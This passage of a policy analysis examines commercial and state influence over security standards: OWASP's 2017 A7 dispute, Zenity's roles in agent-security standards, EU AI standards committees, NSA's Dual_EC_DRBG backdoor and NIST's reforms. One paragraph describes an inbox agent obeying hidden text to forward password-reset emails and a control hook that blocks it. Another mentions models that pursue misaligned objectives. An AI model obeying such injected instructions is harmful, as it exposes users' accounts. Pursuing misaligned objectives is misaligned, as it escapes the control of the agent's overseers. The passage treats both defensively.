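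OWASP's senior employee for projects saw no violation of its policies or norms. Starting in May 2016, the project had invited anyone to submit data, and it published the data it used and released the draft for comment before finalising it. The employee called this edition the most open so far and asked anyone who suspected a breach to file a specific complaint. This response answered the charge that the leaders had broken the rules, but not whether the rules were strict enough.

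Williams defended the entry in Contrast Security's *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*. He argued that attackers could probe most applications undetected until they found a weakness, and said he had been teaching developers about this for at least 15 years. He said both free and commercial tools could help. He also pointed out that the list had included forward-looking entries before. It added cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending unwanted requests, in 2007, and the use of software libraries with known flaws in 2013. On Contrast's financial interest, he said that more than 20 vendors sold RASP and that Contrast gained far more from established entries.

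The argument from precedent is good. Andrew van der Stock, who later took over the list, wrote for OWASP that there was no data on request forgery when he added it in 2007, although nearly every application was vulnerable. By 2017, fewer than 5% of applications were vulnerable.

The commercial argument is weaker, because a company can profit from an entry that also helps its rivals. Suppose 1,000 businesses use RASP and Contrast supplies 100 of them. If the new entry doubled the market while Contrast's share fell from 10% to 8%, Contrast would still gain 60 customers. Its income from the established entries is irrelevant, since they were already on the list.

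Waratek, another RASP vendor, asked OWASP to remove A7 even though it "could presumably benefit" from the entry. It argued that the lack of a product is not a vulnerability in the usual sense, and that OWASP had other lists for recommended defences. It also thought that even an apparent conflict of interest threatened OWASP's credibility, so vendors should supply data but not lead a project that seems to benefit them. Waratek's objection deserves extra weight because it went against its own sales, though it may also have disliked a competitor leading the list.

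In late May, Williams and Wichers handed the project to van der Stock, a consultant at the software security company Synopsys, who brought in three co-leaders. At a summit in June, participants agreed that the community would choose up to two forward-looking entries. According to OWASP's summary, they also decided to ask its board to require every flagship project to have leaders from at least two firms.

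The new team reopened the call for data and received submissions from more than 40 contributors. It used and published 23 of the data sets, which covered over 114,000 applications. The team dropped A7 and the entry on APIs. Based on a survey answered by more than 500 people, it filled the two remaining places with "insecure deserialization" (unpacking data from outside in an unsafe way) and "insufficient logging and monitoring".

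Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the A7 episode was at most an unproven attempt at capture. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Introduction* says the list's purpose is to educate people about the most common and most important web security weaknesses. Critics could reasonably argue that A7 moved the draft away from that public purpose, but the final list didn't include it. Williams certainly acted, since he co-led the list and defended the entry, but his intent is unproven. He had taught the idea for years, which may explain why he started a company to sell it, and he could have sincerely believed in it while also standing to profit.

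The outcome didn't settle what belongs on the list. Van der Stock acknowledged that many people also saw insufficient logging and monitoring as a missing defence, and companies sell products for it. It stayed on the list because the survey supported it. The change was mainly in how entries were chosen. Critics had rejected this type of entry when it came from two leaders, but now hundreds of respondents had backed one.

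Commercial interests also remained, since much of the data came from companies that sell security testing, including Synopsys. The team had to keep flaws that automated tools find easily from outweighing those that people find by hand. The leaders then set the final order in a meeting of about five hours, using the data for how common each flaw was and their own estimates for most other factors. But no single company supplied all the evidence, and anyone could download the data and repeat the analysis.

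### Zenity and the standards for agents

Zenity's position in agent security resembles Contrast's in 2017, but it extends over more documents.

| Document or body | Role of Zenity's staff |
|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | One co-led the list and another led its first entry |
| OWASP's AI vulnerability scoring project | Michael Bargury, co-founder and technology chief, co-leads it |
| OWASP AI Exchange | One is an author |
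| MITRE ATLAS | Researchers contributed 14 techniques and subtechniques |
| CoSAI | One holds a seat on the governing board |
| Agent Control Standard | Bargury co-created it, and he and a colleague coordinated it at launch |

Zenity publishes most of this itself and uses it in its marketing. It advises customers to ask whether a product fits a standard because the vendor helped write that standard. It also offers a guide, *The OWASP GenAI Security Project presents the Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, to reducing the listed risks with its own platform.

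The Agent Control Standard deserves the closest look because it specifies how software should work. It defines "hooks", points at which an agent has to pause while separate software checks its next action. The check can allow, deny or modify the action. If an inbox agent followed hidden text instructing it to forward password-reset emails to a stranger, a hook would pause it before it sent them, and a rule against sending such emails outside the company would block them. The standard also covers records of what an agent did and an inventory of its components.

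The Agent Control Standard project launched on 27 May 2026 at a San Francisco summit whose agenda Zenity had announced. Its press release states that no single company "owns, controls or commercially gates" the specification. The claim about ownership is reasonable, since the licence lets anyone use or change the text, but the claim about control is more doubtful because both coordinators named in the release worked for Zenity.

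OWASP announced on 2 September that it had received the standard as a donation, without naming the donor. The standard's web page, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, also does not mention Zenity, the company whose staff created the standard.

The standard could help Zenity by giving it a uniform way to connect its product to many agents and by increasing demand for software that checks their actions. It could also hurt Zenity, because competitors can use the same hooks and customers can switch vendors more easily. An agent platform could also build the checks in for free. The standard could plausibly benefit the public too, since respondents to NIST's request for information wanted at least one barrier outside the model.

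None of this meets the test for capture. The public interest could be defined as controls that reduce harm at a reasonable cost and work with any vendor's product, and nobody has shown that Zenity moved a document away from that goal. Its employee led the first entry in the agentic Top 10, but that entry covers a risk related to prompt injection, which already ranked first on OWASP's older list for language-model applications, so its position needs no special explanation. Zenity clearly acts to shape standards and openly expects a commercial return, but a company making honest and useful contributions could expect the same.

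Overlapping roles are weak evidence because they are common in a small field whether or not anyone has captured anything. Suppose 10% of security standards are captured, and that vendors' staff lead 80% of the captured ones and 60% of the others. Learning that a vendor's employee leads a standard then raises the probability of capture only from 10% to about 13%:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.13.

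Now suppose reviewers find a requirement that favours the leader's employer and has no technical justification, which happens in 50% of captured standards and 2% of others. The probability that the standard was captured rises to about 79%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why investigators should examine the standard's text and history instead of counting job titles.

Such evidence might include a change record showing that Zenity's staff added a requirement without answering objections to it, or a requirement that only Zenity's product could meet when the standard came out. Internal messages could establish intent. The suspicion would weaken if competing products passed the same tests just as easily, or if the group regularly rejected Zenity's proposals. OWASP could help by publishing the drafts and comments behind each entry, as its web Top 10 team began to do in 2017.

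### OWASP's sponsors

Many vendors besides Zenity have ties to the project. Steve Wilson, who sits on the project's board, works for the security company Exabeam. When OWASP opened the project to sponsorship in November 2024, most of the first eleven sponsors were security vendors, including Lakera, Snyk and Palo Alto Networks (OWASP, 2024).

The OWASP GenAI Security Project lists Gold sponsorship at $22,500 to $35,000 a year and Silver at $7,500 to $15,000, depending on the sponsor's size and funding. At these prices, the two Gold and two Silver sponsors that joined in September 2026 owe a total of $60,000 to $100,000 a year. A vendor that assigns a specialist to drafting for half the year probably spends more on salary than a Gold sponsorship costs, so limits on sponsorship alone would miss much of the vendor's influence.

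Sponsors receive publicity, such as their logo in each document the project produces, a badge for their own material and joint webinars. The project's *Become A Sponsor* page says sponsorship "does not impact project governance", and the listed benefits don't include votes. But some of the money funds the project's data gathering, and data now influences how OWASP ranks risks. A sponsor with no say over a ranking could still benefit if its money paid for more research on the attacks its product stops.

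The sister project, the OWASP AI Exchange, is less careful about this boundary. It lists helping to develop AI security guidelines, standards and regulations as a benefit of sponsorship. Contributors can do that without paying, so the wording may be mostly advertising, but it suggests to companies that sponsorship brings them closer to the drafting.

The GenAI Security Project also publishes guides to security products, which it updated in March (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), and it expanded its product directory in September. A reader can therefore go from OWASP's list of risks to its list of products. This is convenient for a company with no security team, but it gives vendors a reason to want the risks they specialise in to be listed. On its sponsorship page, the project promises neutrality but does not explain how contributors should declare a commercial interest or when they should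 step aside.

### Who writes the EU's AI standards

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, has the best available count of who sits on an AI standards committee. It covers Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), CEN and CENELEC's committee for the AI Act. The committee doesn't publish its membership, and participants must not reveal who else attends under its code of conduct. The group therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people who appeared to be involved.

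| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55% of the 143 members the group identified. The European Commission put the full membership at more than 200, so the true share may be quite different. If there were exactly 200 members, it could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. The group sees no reason to expect bias in which members mention the committee online, but consultants may well advertise such work more than civil servants do.

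Head counts can also understate a large company's influence, because a multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries raised similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Delegation heads must present the position agreed in their own country, but they also influence how it comes across.

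In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry has a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It said that civil society was much better represented than in work on other safety laws, and that the Commission pays for some of this participation. It pointed to its own final check on each standard and to the right of member states and the European Parliament to object. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large companies have more resources. He had published a progress chart for "extra transparency".

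A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is more informative than the head count because it concerns the content of a standard. An expert on the committee told the campaigners that large technology companies pushed for the EU to use this existing management standard. The Commission agreed that it didn't fit the AI Act, because ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. The committee went through the text line by line and departed from it where necessary. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. If the expert's account is right, companies tried to shape the standard in their interest, but the committee and the Commission at least partly stopped them.

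The companies in this dispute wanted lighter duties, unlike a vendor that profits from heavier ones. Consultancies could have an interest in heavier duties if they sell help with compliance. The campaigners' main worry about consultancies is that they don't have to reveal which clients they represent.

Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the EU's ombudsman, who investigates maladministration. The complaint called for the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's role (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission replied that it monitors the work closely but that standardisation is a private activity. It had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held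 no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It can see the membership list, but the list gives each person's national standards body, which may not reveal who pays them.

### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Critics could challenge A7 quickly because they knew where Williams worked. For each entry, OWASP could list the authors' employers and say whether any of them sells a product for that risk. JTC 21 could publish the number of experts from each company without naming anyone, which would address much of the Commission's concern about personal data. But disclosure works only if someone reads it, and people who follow a list because of OWASP's name are unlikely to look up who wrote it.

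Limits on seats can guard against capture even when readers aren't attentive. The rule proposed in 2017, requiring leaders from two different firms, would prevent one company from running a project alone. But two competing RASP vendors would have satisfied it, and both could have profited from A7. A limit on each type of business would work better, although someone would have to define the types. In the EU, a limit would also have to count a company's staff across all national delegations.

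Waratek's proposal goes further by keeping vendors out of leadership wherever they seem to benefit. Williams pointed out that few people do the work on most OWASP projects, so a strict ban could remove the most knowledgeable ones. A common compromise is to let people with a conflict of interest stay but recuse themselves from decisions that affect their employer. This would be difficult for the agentic Top 10 because Zenity markets its platform as a response to the whole list, so its employees would have to recuse themselves from every entry. Vendors could instead draft the entries and leave the final decisions to people who don't sell security products.

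Published data lets outsiders check a ranking without knowing anyone's motives. OWASP's web list has used published data since 2017, and the 2026 list for language-model applications compared votes with incident records. But this check is only as good as the data. Vendors supply much of it, and they most easily find the problems their tools look for. The check is also less useful for new risks with few recorded incidents, where Williams thought expert judgement mattered most.

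The EU already funds four public-interest organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, to take part in European standardisation, but they have no vote. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), one of the four, says collecting comments and attending meetings is a full-time job. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the committee's documents. But civil society experts told the campaigners that their own contributions were improving the drafts, so a funded place can matter even without a vote.

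The committee also has a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a guide for outsiders that goes to more than 250 people. Any stakeholder in a member country can comment on a draft during its public enquiry without joining a national body. But ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that the committee planned strict time limits for handling comments, which could favour organisations with staff available to defend their comments.

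A more ambitious proposal would reduce reliance on these committees. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* recommends a "twin track", in which the existing bodies would continue their work while the Commission could issue its own specifications through an open, participatory process. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding, so that officials depend less on companies. Both proposals would cost public money, and the Commission would still need people who understand the technology.

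Reserving seats for organizations that use agents would bring in people with a direct reason to resist unnecessary purchases. A hospital that runs scheduling agents pays for every control a standard recommends, but also suffers if a useful one is missing. The CNCF's board for user organizations is a precedent, but OWASP's GenAI project reserves no seats for them. These organizations would need a vote on the final text as well as a chance to comment. Even then, a hospital's interests differ from those of its patients, who lose their privacy in a leak but don't pay for the software.

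## State influence over security standards

A government may want a security standard to be strong and also want a secret way around it, because many governments run intelligence services, which benefit when other people's systems are easy to break into. Government agencies can still look neutral when they write standards because they have no security products to sell.

In the United States, two agencies with these interests work together. NIST writes security standards for civilian agencies, while the National Security Agency (NSA) protects military systems and intercepts foreign communications. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) describes NIST as the de facto international source of standards for cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. Companies abroad follow these standards though no law requires them to, and industry sees NIST as an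 "honest broker" that favours no company or country.

NIST depended on NSA from the beginning. When it asked for proposals for a national encryption standard in 1973, it had no cryptographer on its staff, so NSA evaluated them. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who contributed to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), credits NSA with strengthening part of IBM's winning design. But NSA also pressed for 56-bit keys when IBM wanted 64. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the shorter key left attackers with 256 times fewer keys to try. Without its own experts, NIST could not easily tell NSA's helpful advice from its harmful advice.

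### How Dual_EC_DRBG became a standard

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006, NIST recommended four algorithms for generating such numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA had supplied both that algorithm and its default constants. Whoever chose the constants could keep secret information that let them predict the algorithm's output.

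| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Researchers warn the committee drafting a related American standard, which includes NIST staff, of a possible backdoor |
| 2006 | Other researchers show that the output is slightly biased, so it isn't properly random; NIST publishes its recommendation |
| 2007 | Two cryptographers describe the possible backdoor at a public conference |
| September 2013 | Newspapers report on an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards; NIST advises against using Dual EC |
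| April 2014 | NIST removes Dual EC from its draft guidance |
| June 2015 | NIST publishes the final guidance without it |

NSA took Dual EC to ANSI and ISO before it reached NIST. ISO approved it in November 2005, according to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. Kostyuk and Landau argue that this route avoided early public scrutiny, because ANSI's fees kept most universities out and only national bodies could join ISO. NIST then relied on the earlier committees' work, so the three approvals were far from independent.

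NIST responded to the warning about a backdoor by adding a method for users to generate their own constants, but it still recommended NSA's constants and required products to include them to pass its validation. Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, says in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that nobody seems ever to have used the alternative, and that the editing committee ignored or played down outside comments. Felten adds that correcting the bias would also have closed the possible backdoor, but NSA argued that no correction was needed and NIST accepted this.

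NIST staff later told reviewers that they had considered a backdoor in Dual EC unlikely and that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm. They should have asked whether the benefit of recommending it justified the risk of a backdoor. Suppose that a fourth algorithm would give users 1 unit of benefit and a backdoor would do them 100 units of harm. Recommending the algorithm is then a mistake if the chance of a backdoor is above 1%, so a 5% chance is too high even though a backdoor is still unlikely. The benefit of including Dual EC was small, since NIST already had three alternatives and, according to Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen's *Dual EC* (2015), it was much slower than they were.

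The 2013 reports drew on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Felten concluded that Dual EC very probably contained an NSA backdoor, and warned that it would also have left users less secure against criminals and foreign spies. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reports that the NSA does not confirm the documents and declined to discuss Dual EC with Reuters. Reuters had earlier reported that the US government paid the security company RSA $10 million to include the algorithm in a kit for programmers.

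More than 50 validated products implemented Dual EC, though this doesn't show how many people used it. The case is much closer to proven capture than the disputes over vendors are, because the documents are evidence of intent.

### NIST's reforms

In 2014 NIST asked its advisory committee to review what had happened. The committee consulted seven outside experts from Google, Microsoft, Visa, ANSI and three universities. It recommended a more open process and more cryptographers on NIST's staff. It also said NIST may seek NSA's advice but must be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. NIST (2016) then set out its rules for cryptographic standards in NIST IR 7977.

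| Problem with Dual EC | Rule in NIST IR 7977 |
|---|---|
| The guidance listed NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements | NIST credits all significant contributions, and names NSA as an algorithm's designer even when it can't name individuals |
| Staff handled outside comments as they saw fit | NIST publishes and answers comments on drafts, and gives reasons for substantive changes |
| NIST relied on work from committees that few academics could join | NIST considers how open a committee was before adopting its standard |
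| NIST relied on NSA for expertise it lacked | NIST maintains its own expertise and uses outside researchers, including through public competitions |

The rules left the two agencies closely connected. Federal law still required NIST to consult NSA, and their technical staff still met monthly. NIST acknowledged a possible "tension" between its own work and the missions of security agencies, and called formal procedures necessary but insufficient. A year earlier, Kelsey had said more bluntly that the procedural changes were mostly not enough to prevent another Dual EC. He put more hope in independent expertise, a changed culture at NIST and awareness that well-funded attackers might target standards bodies from the inside.

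NIST also promised to review and update the rules in its *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016) every five years. In August 2025, the document's web page still listed only the original edition.

### Whether NIST regained trust

Kostyuk and Landau conclude that NIST soon became a largely trusted developer of international standards again. They point to its work on encryption that can withstand quantum computers and on cryptography for small devices. They also find that neither the European Union nor any private group produced a credible alternative to NIST in the decade after the disclosures.

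Because NIST's standards lacked an alternative, their continued use shows that NIST kept its position, but not necessarily that people trusted it. A company might distrust NIST and still use its standards because its customers' software does, as in the coordination model. Cryptographers can judge an algorithm themselves and gain little by helping an agency they think is dishonest, so their participation in NIST's later projects is better evidence. It suggests that the more open process restored some trust.

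TLS 1.3, the version of the web's encryption protocol that the IETF published in 2018, uses SHA-256, a function NSA designed to check that data hasn't changed. Years of public analysis had given the protocol's engineers reasons to rely on SHA-256 without taking NSA's word for it. TLS 1.3 also offers ChaCha20, a cipher from outside NIST, alongside NIST's own. Some of what looks like renewed trust in NIST may be trust in the outsiders who check its work.

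### ISO's refusal of Simon and Speck

In the summer of 2013, as Snowden's disclosures were beginning, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers it had designed for devices with very little computing power. The US national body proposed them to ISO the following year, and the proposal went to SC 27, the subcommittee on information security.

Several delegates cited Dual EC as a reason for doubt. Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, asked how ISO could expect people to use algorithms from a source that had compromised its standards a few years before. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Menn, "I don't trust the designers." Even Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, said that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent".

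Countries voted on the proposal three times, and it generally needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions:

| Vote | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

As concessions, the NSA dropped the weaker versions of the ciphers and released a 22-page explanation of their design, which critics said contained little new information about security. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it, and four abstained.

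The opponents also had technical objections. Academics had found attacks on reduced versions of the ciphers, and the designers would not fully explain how they had chosen the safety margin. Curtis Dukes, who had led NSA's defensive division, said there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the ciphers. The working group that cancelled the project said its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security or quality, and NSA told ISO that it knew of no technique for exploiting either cipher.

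NSA's past conduct seems to have mattered mainly because it led delegates to demand more proof. They might have accepted an assurance from a designer with a clean record, but they wanted evidence from NSA and did not think they had received enough. Nobody can say how they would have voted on identical ciphers from a university. Their caution was reasonable even if the ciphers were sound. Delegates gave up little by refusing the two ciphers because ISO already had similar ones, and a hidden weakness could have done great harm.

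Another ISO subcommittee, SC 31, which specialises in identification technology, accepted both ciphers. According to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, ISO published standards in November 2018 for using them in radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, the small chips that track goods in a warehouse. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024. The result may have differed because a cipher that runs on a very cheap chip is more valuable to people who make tags than to a general security committee. The case also shows that a state, like a company, can benefit from having more than one forum to try.

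### Influence where countries vote

Each national body has one vote in an ISO ballot, so the United States has no more formal power than Luxembourg. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that influence under such rules depends less on a country's economic power than on how well its domestic system for setting standards fits the international one.

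A well-coordinated national body can tell companies that an international committee is planning a standard while the draft is still easy to change. It can also settle disagreements at home and present a single position abroad. Companies that join the process late may find that others have already written the draft around their own products, and then have to pay to adapt.

A European country typically has one recognised national standards body, with close links to ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The American system has hundreds of competing organisations, and ANSI coordinates them only loosely. This competition may produce good standards at home, but it makes a common American position harder to form.

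To test the argument, Büthe and Mattli asked companies in several American and European industries about their involvement in international standard-setting, including how early they learned of new proposals and how much they influenced the result. European companies generally reported learning of proposals earlier and having more influence than American ones, despite the size of the American economy. These are self-reports, and a company may misjudge its influence. The survey on ISO and the IEC also concerned manufactured products, where companies are less free to ignore these bodies than in software.

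NSA's experience partly fits the theory. According to documents Menn describes, the agency guided Dual EC through four ISO meetings, which shows how far a prepared and persistent delegation can get when few others are paying attention. NSA was also early and persistent with Simon and Speck, and its employees edited the draft, but several delegations had the expertise and motivation to resist. In the February 2017 vote, 26 countries abstained and 23 took a side, so eight opponents were enough to block the proposal. Many national bodies cannot assess a cipher, which gives those that can much more influence than one vote in 49.

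### National aims in agent standards

The American government has been open about wanting to lead on agent standards. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, and its mission changed too. MeriTalk reports that officials chose the new name to emphasise innovation and security, and that the Trump administration has moved NIST's AI work away from evaluating existential risks and towards security practices and measurement. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, said NIST should concentrate on standards. The shift was partial, since CAISI still asked in its request for information on agent security about models that might "pursue misaligned objectives" without any attacker.

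CAISI proposed and runs the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST, the initiative's aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST has served national interests before. Its 2016 rules mention the competitiveness of American suppliers, who sell products built on its standards worldwide. But the same rules also treat acceptance abroad as a goal in its own right, which gives NIST a reason to consider foreign users' concerns. The stated aim of "dominance" gives foreign officials more reason to wonder whose concerns will come first.

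Bucknall and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, has also started developing standards for agents. So has the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are governments. The study excludes geopolitics and does not identify who proposed the ITU's work, so it would be premature to attribute that work to any one country. It found no agent-specific standards from ISO/IEC's AI committee, SC 42, so there is no vote on agents yet to compare with the one on Simon and Speck.

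The United States will have to coordinate its position across these bodies. ANSI represents it at ISO, and the State Department represents it at the ITU. MCP belongs to a foundation in which governments have no vote.

A government's language is an uncertain guide to its aims, although other countries can at least learn from the American wording what to watch for. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for countries to coordinate safety evaluations, incident reporting and the governance of agents, and calls itself a "public good for the international community". Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote it, and its contributors include staff from CAICT and the British Standards Institution. It states that it does not represent any country's position. Its proposals may be sincere, but shared evaluation methods could also favour whoever writes them,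 just as a protocol can.

### Acceptance abroad and the value of state support

The NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers are good evidence that a standard can lose support abroad when people suspect the state behind it. But that suspicion followed evidence of sabotage, which is much more serious than a state announcing that it wants to lead, and delegates did not object to the NSA for being loyal to its country. Kostyuk and Landau's account of NIST suggests that foreign users can tolerate a standard-setter with national interests if its process is open and its standards are good.

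State support also has advantages. Since 1995 NIST has run a programme that tests whether products implement its cryptographic standards correctly, and it employs researchers who can maintain a standard for decades after a company might have lost interest. TCP/IP began as a US military project, and the rest of the world still adopted it.

Support of this kind is less dependable for agents so far. CAISI's mission has changed once and its name twice since June 2025, and a company planning around its guidance can't be sure that the next administration will keep the programme. NIST as a whole has a much longer record, so agent work added to its ordinary catalogue of controls will probably last longer than work tied to one initiative.

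A state's motives also matter less when outsiders can check what it proposes. NSA is openly named as an author of the ten practices it issued with NIST and CISA in October, but advice to limit an agent's network access is easy to judge on its merits, so a foreign company can follow it without trusting NSA. The company would have more reason to be cautious about a security test with secret scoring, or an identity system that lets only certain organisations vouch for agents, because either could contain an advantage that is hard to see or remove.

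Foreign users can also reject American agent standards more easily than they could NIST's cryptography. Few institutions could have replaced NIST in 2013, but agent developers can already choose among documents from governments, formal standards bodies and private groups, and most developers have not yet built much on any one government's work. Talk of dominance is therefore likely to reduce support for NIST more on agents than it would on encryption.

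## Whether authoritative standards make agents more secure

A developer may have good reason to trust the body behind a standard and still suffer an attack after following it. A standard improves security only if its advice is sound, people carry it out, and harm falls as a result. These conditions largely determine a body's output legitimacy, but a standard can have great authority and still fail any of them.

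Password rules show that advice can be unsound, and that people can fail to carry out sound advice. The IRS, the US tax agency, required organisations that hold federal tax data to make users change their passwords regularly. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) points out that such rules encourage people to write new passwords down near their desks, so some organisations might have made a better choice without the standard. NIST's guidelines now discourage forcing regular changes, but *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) found that outdated rules on password expiry were still common in the policies of 135 American and Canadian colleges and universities.

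An organisation can also suffer harm when it appears to have done everything right. Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS, the payment card standard, in September 2013, and Target suffered a massive data breach that November. This doesn't show that PCI DSS is useless, because there might have been more breaches without it.

### Gaps in standards that people follow exactly

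Stevens and colleagues assumed that organisations followed a standard perfectly and looked for what could still go wrong. Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in security divided up three American standards: the IRS rules, PCI DSS and the electric grid standard CIP 007-6. At least three of them read each document line by line. They rated each problem by how likely it was and how much damage it could do.

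| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Rated high or extremely high risk | Experts' verdict on a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 of 20 confirmed, 1 plausible |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 of 20 confirmed, 2 plausible |
| CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 of 9 confirmed, 7 plausible |

Some of the 148 problems were simple omissions. The IRS procedure for restoring backups after a break-in didn't tell technicians to check the backups first, so a technician following it could reinstall the attacker's software. PCI DSS applied only to the part of a network that held card data, so a company could pass an audit with no protection on neighbouring machines. It also required extra audit checks only for companies that had installed automated monitoring, so a company could avoid those checks by not installing it.

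Four outside experts reviewed 49 of the problems, favouring the riskiest. They confirmed 36 from experience, called ten plausible and rejected three. The grid standard did much better than the other two. Its reviewer had helped write standards in the same series, which may have made him more lenient, but he pointed out that other documents in the series covered some of the gaps. The researchers had deliberately read each standard in isolation, so they may have overstated the danger to organisations that follow several at once.

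The audit shows that full compliance can leave an organisation exposed. It doesn't show whether compliant organisations suffer fewer breaches, because Stevens and colleagues didn't count breaches. It does suggest that compliance can take time away from security work. New York City's cyber team spent about four months preparing for one IRS audit. *COMMAND* (2022) makes a similar criticism of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products.

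Mistakes like these are more serious in an authoritative standard because everyone who defers to it copies them. Yet Stevens and colleagues found no clear way to report a flaw in a standard. They contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automated replies. They had more success with PCI DSS, whose working group changed the rule about neighbouring machines in the next version. The bodies that issue agent standards could avoid this problem by accepting reports of bad advice the way software companies accept bug reports.

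### Seals that attract less trustworthy companies

Some standards come with a seal that companies can show to customers. Seals can suffer from adverse selection, where the companies most eager to get one are those that least deserve it.

Suppose 1,000 companies sell AI agents, of which 900 are secure and 100 are not. A new seal requires only a fee and a self-assessment. Most of the secure companies already have a good reputation and don't need the seal, so only 10% of the 900 apply. The insecure companies have more need to reassure customers, and 30% of them apply. Every applicant gets the seal.

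| | Secure | Insecure | Share insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the seal | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| Without the seal | 810 | 70 | 8% |

A customer who looks for the seal is now three times as likely to choose an insecure company. If the issuer inspected applicants and rejected nine in ten of the insecure ones, about 3% of companies with the seal would be insecure (3 of 93), compared with 11% of the rest. A seal is evidence of security only if secure companies are more likely to get it than insecure ones.

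A real privacy seal showed the same pattern. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular websites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Of 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

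TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, although the group was too small to show that they were safer than average. BBBOnLine's checks created a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both sides could be right if the applicants started out much worse than average, because the seal could have improved every one of them and still left them worse than other sites. SiteAdvisor also penalised behaviour that TRUSTe allowed, such as sending large numbers of emails, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study is therefore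 better evidence about whether customers should have relied on the seal than about its effect on the sites that had it.

The same problem could affect agent standards. A vendor's claim to follow a risk list may cost even less than TRUSTe's seal did. Customers have little reason to rely on that claim unless someone independent checks it.

### How the web adopted encryption

People can take years to follow sound advice, as the history of HTTPS shows. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, stops anyone on the network between a user and a website from reading or altering what the two exchange. The IETF published the specification in 2000, but for years websites used HTTPS mainly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. Websites had to pay for a digital certificate and go through a difficult installation, and they lost little by leaving their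 visitors unprotected.

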